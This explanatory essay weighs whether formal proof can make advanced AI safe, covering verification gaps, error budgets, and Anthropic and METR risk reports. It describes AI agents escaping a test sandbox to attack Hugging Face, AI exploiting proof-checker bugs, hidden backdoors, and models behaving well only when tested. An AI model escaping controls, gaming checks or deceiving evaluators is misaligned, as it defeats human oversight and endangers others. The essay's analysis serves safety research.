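# The debate over whether provable safety can scale to general AI

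## Formal verification and the proposal to apply it to AI

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers developed it for computer programs and chips, and by 2000 chip designers routinely used automatic provers, as Tegmark and Omohundro note in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They and other prominent researchers want to extend it to artificial intelligence, including future systems more capable than people, so that a proof guarantees the limits on what a system can do. Critics answer that a proof holds for a mathematical description, and that nobody can yet describe the world, or what people want from it, well enough for the proof to protect anyone.

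### Proofs and tests

A property is something that should always, or never, be true of a system. For example, a lift should never move with its doors open. A specification states what the system must or must not do, in a language exact enough to allow only one interpretation. The implementation is whatever does the work, usually a program. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) arranges these as levels of abstraction with reality at the bottom, and argues that the gap between each level and the next is a substantial difficulty for formal methods.

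In formal verification, a proof is a series of steps that ends in the statement that the implementation meets the specification. Each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Finding a proof can take experts years, but a small trusted program, called a checker, can verify it mechanically. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that fits in 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Anyone who trusts the checker does not need to trust, or even understand, the person or machine that found the proof.

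Testing works differently: the tester runs the program on chosen inputs and looks at the results. Testing gives confidence and proof gives a guarantee, writes de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. A very small program is enough to show where the difference comes from. It reverses a list, and de Moura uses it in slides about Lean, the programming language and proof assistant that de Moura created:

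```
def reverse : List α → List α
  | []      => []
  | x :: xs => reverse xs ++ [x]
```

The second line is the rule for an empty list, which stays empty. The third is the rule for a list made of an item x followed by the remaining items xs. It reverses xs, then puts x at the end.

Suppose the specification requires the reversed list to have as many items as the original. A tester can try an empty list, a list of three numbers and a list of a thousand names, but there are infinitely many possible lists. Even if every list had exactly 64 items, each a zero or a one, there would be about 18 billion billion of them. A machine that tested a billion per second would need more than 580 years to test them all.

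The proof has two steps. First, given the empty list, the program returns the empty list, so the length is unchanged. Second, suppose the program preserves the length of some list xs, and put one more item x in front of xs. The program reverses xs and adds x at the end, so the result is one item longer than xs, as is the new list. Every list can be built from the empty one by adding items at the front, so the claim holds for every list. This is a proof by induction. It covers infinitely many inputs because it is based on the program's two rules, which are finite.

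The same kind of reasoning works on software that people use. De Moura reports that a general-purpose AI, with little human guidance, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem covers every input smaller than one gibibyte, at every compression level. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) described an attempt to break the verified library. An AI agent ran 105 million tests on the code, with the theorems removed so that it would not know the code was verified. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had written any theorems. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs and every Lean proof assumes is correct. Supporters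 of the proof can cite the test as strong evidence for it, but the test also shows that attackers can target code the proof doesn't cover.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. A proof system is complete if every true statement it can express has a proof in it. Soundness matters far more for safety, because an unsound checker can certify a dangerous design. Incompleteness is a lesser problem, since it only causes some safe designs to be rejected.

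A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs even if the logic it implements is sound. On 25 July 2026 somebody published a bogus Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, and both Lean's own checker and an independent one, Nanoda, accepted it, according to Openwall (2026). Three days later, Lean (2026) published a repair, with a release note explaining that a malicious program could trick the checker into accepting a proof of any theorem. Nanoda did not have that bug, but it had another, and one file could exploit both. De Moura, quoted by Openwall, said that "this is going to keep happening", because AIs are good at finding such bugs. Tegmark and Omohundro write that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. That is true of the mathematics, but a checker with a bug can still accept a false proof, which is a good reason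 to keep the checker small and to run more than one.

Models can also be sound or complete. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann (2025) explains that a model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. Her example is a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact value, which is imprecise but can still be right. Verification experts often want a sound over-approximation, a model loose enough to include everything the real system can do and perhaps more. For example, a model of a pedestrian might allow a step in any direction at any speed up to a sprint. If a car provably avoids every pedestrian who fits that description, it avoids the real one, whatever that person decides to do. But a very loose model includes so many bad possibilities that no useful action passes verification.

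### What a proof leaves open

Three different gaps can separate a proof from the safety that people hope to get from it.

A proof closes the implementation gap, the difference between what a system does and what its specification says, under certain assumptions. The best-documented case is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs on a machine can access. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that the kernel does what its specification describes and nothing more. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions, which include that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct on one family of processors, and that some 1,200 lines of start-up code work correctly. The developers regard the list as a strength because someone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few specific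 items instead of many thousands of lines of code.

The model gap is the difference between the mathematical description and the world. seL4's confidentiality proof shows that secrets do not leak through any channel in the formal model of the hardware, but its developers acknowledge that the model omits some channels, such as the time an operation takes. The proof therefore does not cover an attacker who measures timing, or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. More proof does not help, because the proof starts from the model. Measurement and experiment can narrow the gap, and a sound over-approximation can make the rest harmless. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is how often anyone can build such an over-approximation for a complicated part of the world.

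The specification gap is the difference between what the specification says and what people want. In the list example, the specification requires only that the length stay the same, so a program that returns its list unchanged meets it. Such a program is easily ruled out by also requiring that reversing two joined lists gives the second one reversed, followed by the first one reversed. Omissions are harder to see in larger systems. The seL4 developers warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Proof can narrow this gap but can't close it completely, because what people want is in their heads. The seL4 team proved that their long, technical specification implies two short properties that an outsider can judge: nobody changes data without permission, and nobody reads it without permission.

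### Guaranteed safe AI

For a compression library the model gap is small, because the requirement concerns only the program's inputs and outputs. Harm to people depends on what happens after the program produces its output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI", or GS AI, for approaches that try to extend proof to those later effects. A system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. One of the paper's examples, a self-driving car, illustrates each component.

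The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. For the car, it would cover the vehicle's other parts, the road, the weather, and the behaviour of other drivers and pedestrians, with probabilities or ranges of possibilities where the exact behaviour is unknown. Engineers can write the model by hand if the setting is simple enough. Otherwise, they have to use machine learning to produce some of it, ideally in a form that experts can read and audit. Under the definition, the model should include every potential future effect relevant to the safety specification. This is a demanding condition, although the model can omit effects that have no bearing on safety.

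The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. For the car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", a set of formal rules with an order of priority, plus a smaller core of rules that a backup system maintains when the car meets conditions outside its model. Rules about keeping a distance are fairly easy to formalise, but a rule that a chatbot should never give harmful advice is hard to formalise because "harmful" is vague and the effect of advice depends on who acts on it and how. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express how much risk society accepts, ideally as decided by the public through collective deliberation.

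The verifier takes the AI system, or a single output, and establishes how far it satisfies the specification according to the world model. The strongest verifiers produce a certificate that a simple checker can confirm. Weaker ones produce a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that improves with more computation. The AI itself can remain a black box. In the version favoured in most proposals, a gatekeeper lets an output take effect only if the verifier can show that it meets the specification.

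### The parties to the dispute

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, take the boldest position. In a 2023 paper, they call provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all tasks, and propose hardware that won't run code without an attached proof. They expect the final deployed systems to be mostly ordinary verified programs, with neural networks used to discover the algorithms. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, still argues for that division of labour. In another talk with the same title, he describes a toy example in which an automatic tool turned what a neural network had learned about addition into Python code. A proof covering only that code, not the network, then showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, including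 those outside the training set.

Dalrymple, then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wrote the 2024 paper with sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in the most dangerous AI systems and that developers should have to supply quantitative guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their proposal is broader than the one Tegmark and Omohundro made on their own, because it accepts bounds on probability as well as outright proofs.

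*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is the longest critique. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete symbolic rules that proof requires, and so expects no strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. But Dickson thinks verification will remain useful for software, as it was for the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars.

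Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for testing Python programs, likes formal verification and wants it to be one of the methods used to make AI safe. But in a 2024 talk, Hatfield-Dodds objected to exaggerated claims about what it can do, arguing that neural networks are far too large for verification tools and that using a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches the world.

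Nora Ammann, a co-author of the GS AI paper, replied to both critics in 2025. She claims that the approach deserves serious investment and that no objection so far has undermined the case for it, though she does not claim that it is certain to succeed or that it would deal with every risk from AI. She agrees with the critics' central point that the guarantees are about a model of the world, but she argues that the guarantees need a sound model, which does not have to be exact.

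## What a safety guarantee does and does not promise

Even with a sound model, guarantees can vary widely in strength. Both sides use "provable" and "guaranteed" for strong and weak claims alike, and some of their disagreement comes from mistaking one claim for another.

Suppose an AI sends orders to a DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA, and the maker guarantees that the machine will not produce smallpox. The maker might mean that producing smallpox is impossible, or that the chance is at most one in a million per order. Either claim might hold only if the maker's model of the machine and its surroundings is right. The guarantee might last a day, after which the operators must verify the system again or switch it off.

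Tegmark has made the strongest of these claims. In a 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he asked for proof, meaning harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics". *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* describes a more modest kind of proof, in which engineers use the measured failure rates of a car's parts to derive a proven probability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest adding a time limit, after which the system would shut down or move to a safe mode unless it passed verification again. Shorter periods are easier to verify, but harm can come long after the action that causes it. A guarantee that nobody is harmed today doesn't cover a virus that the system makes today and that spreads next month, unless the specification also forbids making it.

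### Grades of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three components by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The numerical grades for one component do not correspond to those for another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
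| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic at the top, with neural networks tying some human concepts to physical states | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
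| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run leaves uncovered |
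| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that reaching those levels takes a lot of specialist labour, even for simple properties of ordinary software. They consider Level 9 enough for a formal proof, since people need to understand only the checker.

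A high grade in one column cannot make up for a low grade in another. A Level 10 verifier combined with a Level 1 world model would produce a short, readable proof about a simulator that nobody understands. Engineers can also mix grades within one system, for example by modeling the sensors very strictly and the people nearby more loosely. A safety proof therefore has to be judged together with the world model and safety specification it relies on.

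### The error budget

A little probability theory shows how much the model matters. Let e be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows if the model is sound, and let d be the probability that the model is unsound. Harm can happen with a sound model or with an unsound one, so

```
P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)
        ≤ e × (1 − d) + 1 × d
        ≤ e + d
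```

The second line assumes the worst about an unsound model, namely that harm is certain, because the proof says nothing about that case.

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of failure is at most one in a million if its model of the world is sound, and there is a 5% chance that the model is unsound. The total risk is then at most 5.0001%. Tightening the proof's bound to one in a billion still leaves this limit just over 5%, but halving the chance that the model is unsound cuts it almost in half. To promise a total risk below one in ten thousand, somebody has to justify being at least 99.99% confident in the model, and a proof that assumes the model is sound can't justify that confidence.

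The bound may be too pessimistic, since an unsound model does not always lead to disaster. If it led to harm only 1% of the time, the 5% would shrink to one in 2,000, which is still 500 times the figure in the proof. The pessimistic assumption looks more reasonable against an intelligent opponent. Omohundro writes that weak models often suffice against a typical human adversary, but that a powerful AI will look for the model's weaknesses and try to exploit them.

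Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* discusses the same limit for arguments in general. Even a mathematical argument may contain a mistake, and the chance that it does limits how confident we can be in its conclusion. An argument that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion probability gives little assurance that the risk is that low if one in a thousand such arguments is wrong.

Repeated actions also add to the risk. Suppose the model is certain to be sound, and an AI takes a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. The chance that none of them fails is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. To keep that chance at 1%, the risk per action would have to be about a hundred times lower, at one in a hundred million. If the failures are not independent, the chance of at least one could be much lower,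 because they might all happen together, or it could be as high as 100%.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, they conclude that the system meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that gives about 90% over a hundred steps and 37% over a thousand. This is the best argument for short time limits. But the formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, and a mistake built into the model from the start would be present however short the period.

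### The quarrel over the words

*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the AI research institute MIRI, uses examples from cryptography to explain why "provably secure" misleads people. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system would be as hard as factoring a large number, but nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Soon afterwards Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker who could trick a user into decrypting a chosen message could break the system much more easily. The formal requirements had not covered that attack. Proofs can also be wrong. A signature scheme published in 2007 came with a four-page security proof, but two years later other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break.

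Muehlhauser still wanted proofs because they are more precise and give more confidence than any other method. The essay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the same institute, who argues that if the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because "there are no independent sources of failure". By contrast, each of the million risky actions above adds to the danger. Proof can therefore make e extremely small, even for a very complicated program, but it does little to reduce d.

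The dispute over AI began when Dickson wrote that most advocates of guaranteed safe AI believe they can "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex systems in the physical world, not just estimate those rates. Agustin Martinez Suñe called this inaccurate and unfair to the 2024 paper, which allows the specification to include probabilities of harm and the verifier to produce a bound on them. Ammann made the same point in her reply to the critics, and called the choice between total certainty and a mere estimate a false dichotomy.

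The advocates as a group do not promise zero failures, although two of them have used language that invites that reading. Dickson cites a passage in which Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only hope for "a guaranteed solution to the control problem" because even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible". They also write that their proposed hardware would make it physically impossible to break its rules. Dickson reads them correctly, but the definition in the 2024 paper, which both men also signed, also accepts bounds on probability. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning AGI that lacks "quantitative safety bounds at least".

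Dickson also made a better argument: a guarantee that a DNA synthesiser will make a dangerous pathogen no more than 1% of the time is of little interest, because one failure could be catastrophic and people will try repeatedly to cause it. Dickson also suspects that getting even 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as getting close to 100%, and asked for an example of a looser bound that would be useful. The arithmetic above supports the first point. Yet many failure rates lie between 1% and zero, and other industries work within that range. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. That improvement was valuable, though bridges seldom face an opponent looking for the weakest one.

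Some people who work on verification have moved away from the word "guarantee". Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods for AI, describes proof as one layer of defence in depth, which means relying on several imperfect safeguards. A proof can close the implementation gap in one module, but attackers can still exploit the model gap or the specification gap. One participant in the discussion of Ammann's reply said that if people agree with this, "guaranteed safe AI" is a misnomer. Another said that the overall portfolio of safety methods is layered, but the guaranteed safe approach is not meant to be another imperfect layer. Hatfield-Dodds found it odd that advocates plan to monitor systems for unexpected behaviour, since a real guarantee would make this pointless.

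That last objection works only against an unconditional guarantee. If the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, a monitor can check that condition by comparing the model's predictions with events, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend one for that reason. They also endorse defence in depth by name, but Omohundro, according to Dougherty, said in an email that he would rather try to close the gap between specification and world than fully embrace it. He prefers to use a stack of engineering models, each justified by the one beneath it. The word "guaranteed" accurately describes the step from model to conclusion, but calling a deployed system guaranteed without stating the conditions promises more than the 2024 definition does.

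### Four conditions for a deployed system

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) lists four conditions that must hold for a valid proof to protect a real system. Kang and Kim illustrate these conditions partly with a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI was running AI agents on hacking exercises inside an isolated test environment. The agents escaped through a software package registry, the only part of the environment connected to the internet, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment but had no proof that it was secure, so the breach was not a failure of formal verification. Kang and Kim ask where a proof could have failed if there had been one.

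1. **The verifier must be sound.** After the Lean repair of July 2026, a later version fixed three more soundness bugs, which OpenAI had reported. An AI agent had turned one of them into two different ways of proving a falsehood.

2. **The underlying theory must be consistent.** An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that a dangerous program is safe. For a statement that a program never breaks a rule, consistency is also enough to make a proved statement true. Suppose the theory proves that the program is safe, but some input makes it break the rule after a certain number of steps. Running the program on that input yields a proof of the violation, so the theory proves both the statement and its opposite, and is inconsistent.

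3. **The mathematical definitions must be adequate.** This is the specification gap again: a proof that a program satisfies a rule labelled "no escape" helps only if the rule covers what people would call an escape.

4. **The schema must be adequate.** Kang and Kim use "schema" for the rules that connect each symbol in the model to something in the real system, so this condition concerns the model gap. In July the tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the real one could also be made to send requests of its own. A proof about the tested model would have been valid, and the agents would have escaped anyway.

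In the error budget, d has to cover the chance that any of the four conditions fails. If each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be at most 4%, whether or not the failures were related. The risks are unlikely to be equal. Every proof in the same theory depends on the same consistency assumption, which mathematicians have studied for a century, and many proofs can share a checker and a library of definitions. The schema, however, has to be examined again for each deployed system, where an adversary can probe it. Kang and Kim still think it is very valuable to replace a new, untested safety claim with four known places to look for failures.

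### Safety as a property of the whole system

Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, thinks the "system" is usually defined too narrowly. In a comment on *Provably Safe AI*, a list of projects compiled by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, he wrote that none of the proposed approaches guarantees safety, because safety is a property of a whole system, including its social and technical surroundings. He asked readers to try writing a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without also blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research.

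The idea comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Leveson argues that software cannot itself be unsafe because it cannot catch fire or explode, though the physical equipment it sends signals to can. The blogger egdaylight also quotes the column's claims that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". The philosopher James Fetzer had argued something similar in 1988. If Leveson is right about accidents, proof removes a kind of error that seldom causes them. Proof can help more against deliberate attacks. The agents in July chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities, and verified code can exclude some flaws of that kind.

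Others have applied the argument to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats safety as emerging from technical components, people and institutions together, so nobody can establish it by examining the AI alone. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Safety Category Error* (2026), advises, "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." A post on loss of control that borrows the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes her view that responsibility for safety must be spread appropriately across companies, regulators and the rest of society.

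Advocates of provable safety accept more of this argument than one might expect from the debate. Tegmark and Omohundro call Leveson's book excellent and cite its systems approach as relevant to both present harms and existential threats. Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantee for an AI together with the hardware and software around it, and note that this wider scope can make specification easier. For example, engineers can formally specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise every pedestrian correctly.

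People's behaviour is harder to guarantee. A synthesiser might come with a proof that it will not make any sequence on a list of dangerous ones. Whether anybody is safer also depends on who keeps the list up to date, whether laboratory staff bypass the machine when it blocks legitimate work, and whether a customer it turns away can buy from a supplier with no such check. A world model can include these factors as assumptions, and Hatfield-Dodds would then ask for evidence that they hold. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, working out directly what could go wrong and why.

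## The case that only proof can make superhuman AI safe

Threat modelling can overlook a threat, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect a superhuman AI to find whatever people overlooked. Their argument for proof has four premises:

1. A capable enough adversary will find and exploit any flaw that exists.
2. Tests cannot show that no flaw exists.
3. A proof can show it, whoever wrote the proof, because checking is cheap and requires no trust in the author.
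4. Mathematics and physics bind even a superintelligence, so it cannot do what a proof has ruled out.

They conclude that humanity should build its most dangerous technology on proof, even at great expense. World output in 2023 was about $105 trillion, and they ask whether survival is worth $1 trillion, or $50 trillion. But the stakes justify spending on whatever reduces the risk most, and that is proof only if the four premises hold.

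### What each premise needs

The first premise is a prediction about how well an adversary can search. Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that a system without a safety proof must have a flaw, and they say a powerful AI "may well" find it. But a flaw can exist and still be too hard to find. Anyone who guesses the right 256-bit key can read a message encrypted with it, but there are about 10^77 keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. An attacker would need a shortcut, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. People trust the encryption because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. The hardware Tegmark and Omohundro propose would use cryptographic signatures, so part of their design depends on this kind of evidence, which is weaker than proof.

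The premise is much more plausible for most software, since flaws are common and attackers do not need to be superhuman. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that evaluators spent several months testing ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day.

The second premise is false for a system with few possible inputs, because a tester can try them all, and that amounts to a proof. With too many inputs to try, tests can still limit how often the system fails. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is given by

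```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
       p ≈ 3 / n
```

A million trials without a failure therefore justify 95% confidence that the rate is below three in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening probably fails less than once per million miles. The formula supports that inference with only about 63% confidence, and 95% would take three million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the figure might no longer hold if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

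An adversary invalidates this kind of inference. A harmful input might turn up once in a billion random trials, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time. The paper also cites work on backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it receives a hidden trigger and are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing that trigger. A system that can tell a test from real use could also behave well only during the test. The second premise therefore looks sound for advanced AI.

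The third premise holds only if someone can find the proof and the checker is sound and out of the AI's reach. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write the code and the proof but not the checker. Someone still has to judge whether the proved statement is the right one. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specification, with an AGI helping to make sure it leaves out nothing important. Anyone who relies on that help has to trust the AGI again, because no checker can catch a mistake in the specification.

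The fourth premise is true of the laws of physics, but a proof can use only a description of them. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that shows the difference. Someone with access to a chip's manufacture adds a hidden capacitor that opens a back door once a rare instruction has charged it. A proof about the chip's logical design would not cover the capacitor, because the design does not contain it. They propose provably protecting the factory as well, and they list tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the research problems they hope others will take up. The premise therefore depends on a theory of physical security that did not exist when they wrote.

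### What regulators ask of aircraft and reactors

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with aircraft and nuclear plants, an argument that depends less on a superhuman adversary. They argue that some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous, so above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, instead of others having to show that they are unsafe. Society could then set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size.

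Regulators in these industries require the maker to show that a machine is safe, but they do not require a proof covering the whole machine. American and European rules for large airliners require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one per billion flight hours. By the formula above, showing this through tests alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of nonstop flying by a thousand aircraft.

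To calculate such figures, manufacturers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that could cause a disaster, and then combine the components' measured failure rates. If each of two redundant sensors fails once in a thousand flights, and the failures are independent, they fail together once in a million flights. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice, they fail together about once in ten thousand flights, a hundred times as often.

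Software has no wear rate to measure, so aviation regulators look at how developers produced it. Under DO-178C, the standard they accept, developers trace the code to written requirements, review it and test it. For the most critical programs, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. An optional supplement, DO-333, allows formal proof to replace some of the reviews and tests.

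Nuclear regulators also combine risk estimates with design rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a probabilistic risk assessment for new reactor designs and uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Its design rules require the main safety systems to keep working after any single component fails. Britain's regulator asks operators for a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough.

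These industries are a good precedent for making developers justify their systems, with numbers where possible, but a poor one for the claim that only proof is enough. The same is true of Tegmark and Omohundro's comparison with medicine, where a company has to "prove" to regulators that a drug is safe. The company does so with clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence from a sample of patients.

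Advocates of guaranteed safe AI can reply that these methods depend on engineers knowing a machine's parts and how they fail. Nobody has a list of a large neural network's parts and their failure rates, and a superhuman AI, unlike a jet engine, might look for gaps in its own safety case. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers, might eventually supply something like a fault tree for a single model. Without one, AI developers can produce the same kinds of safety documents as aviation engineers, but they cannot do the analysis that makes aviation's numbers believable.

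### From "proof would suffice" to "only proof will do"

Tegmark and Omohundro use "only" in two different claims. In their abstract, they call provable safety the only path that guarantees controlled AGI. This is close to true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. Later they call it "likely the only way to avoid existential risk", a much stronger claim, because it implies that systems without proofs will probably end in disaster.

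They concede that the world's infrastructure could be safe even if nobody had written a proof. But they object that people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. So the disagreement is about whether evidence short of proof can ever justify enough confidence in a system that may be trying to mislead its examiners.

"Absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence", they write. This is a fair warning about an AI that can recognise a test and adapt to it, but taken literally, as a claim about all evidence, it is wrong. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a dangerous flaw, and runs a search that would find such a flaw nine times out of ten. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. This calculation depends on knowing how often the search finds a flaw that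 is there. For metal fatigue, engineers can measure how often an inspection finds a known crack. For an AI that can adapt to tests, nobody knows the rate, and it may fall as the AI improves.

In their 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues leave more room for other methods. They ask for a safety case with quantifiable guarantees, which can use empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both. They mention several ways to get stronger bounds from experiments, including adversarial testing, simulations with randomised conditions, and a theory of how neural networks generalise, which might let a tester extrapolate from a limited set of inputs to a wider one. They still expect a model-based approach to be necessary for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early autonomous abilities. Their reason is that every experiment relies on the test conditions resembling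 real use, and powerful AI will itself create new conditions.

That is a good reason to doubt experiments, but it does not show that proof is the only alternative. A model-based guarantee also needs an assumption that nobody can prove, that the world model is sound. The choice is between two assumptions, and which is safer may vary from case to case. Proof has a clear advantage for a DNA synthesiser that accepts only sequences on an approved list, because the model can be simple. For a chatbot that advises millions of people, a tester can at least sample real conversations, while a modeller would have to describe how people respond to advice.

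Hatfield-Dodds wants to extend empirical methods and use proof where it works. This is compatible with the second, third and fourth premises but requires some doubt about the first. If an adversary will find every flaw, and one flaw is enough for a catastrophe, any unproved component could be fatal. The mixed strategy makes sense if an attacker has to get through several safeguards in a row and the defenders have a fair chance of noticing an attempt before it succeeds. Both conditions are realistic for current systems but much less certain for systems far more capable than people.

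### Assurance without proof in 2026

The best public evidence of how much developers can show without proof comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its staff have published several assessments of the danger from misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from the models then deployed at "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The next summer, the company raised its rating to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the new assessment. The commentary also mentions that Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse.

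Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument about misalignment in eight claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims are more weakly worded, using only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training of the models in question, and direct tests of their behaviour. Weaker reasons can legitimately combine to support a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they are independent. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could make the direct tests misleading, and earlier models that did the same would have made the record of experience misleading too. Anthropic lists this awareness of testing among the limitations of its argument. It was also the main disagreement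 that the evaluation group METR (2026) had with an earlier report in March.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, also reviewed the August argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

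Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, since a model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training because they had little confidence in the tests of the models' aims or the systems for catching bad behaviour. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

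Limited ability becomes a weaker reason to think a model is safe as models become more capable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of the existing trend, which the results fitted, and partly because of information from Anthropic. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Nobody can use limited ability to argue that a superhuman system is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that the argument will need another basis, and the reviewers did not find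 one in Anthropic's safeguards.

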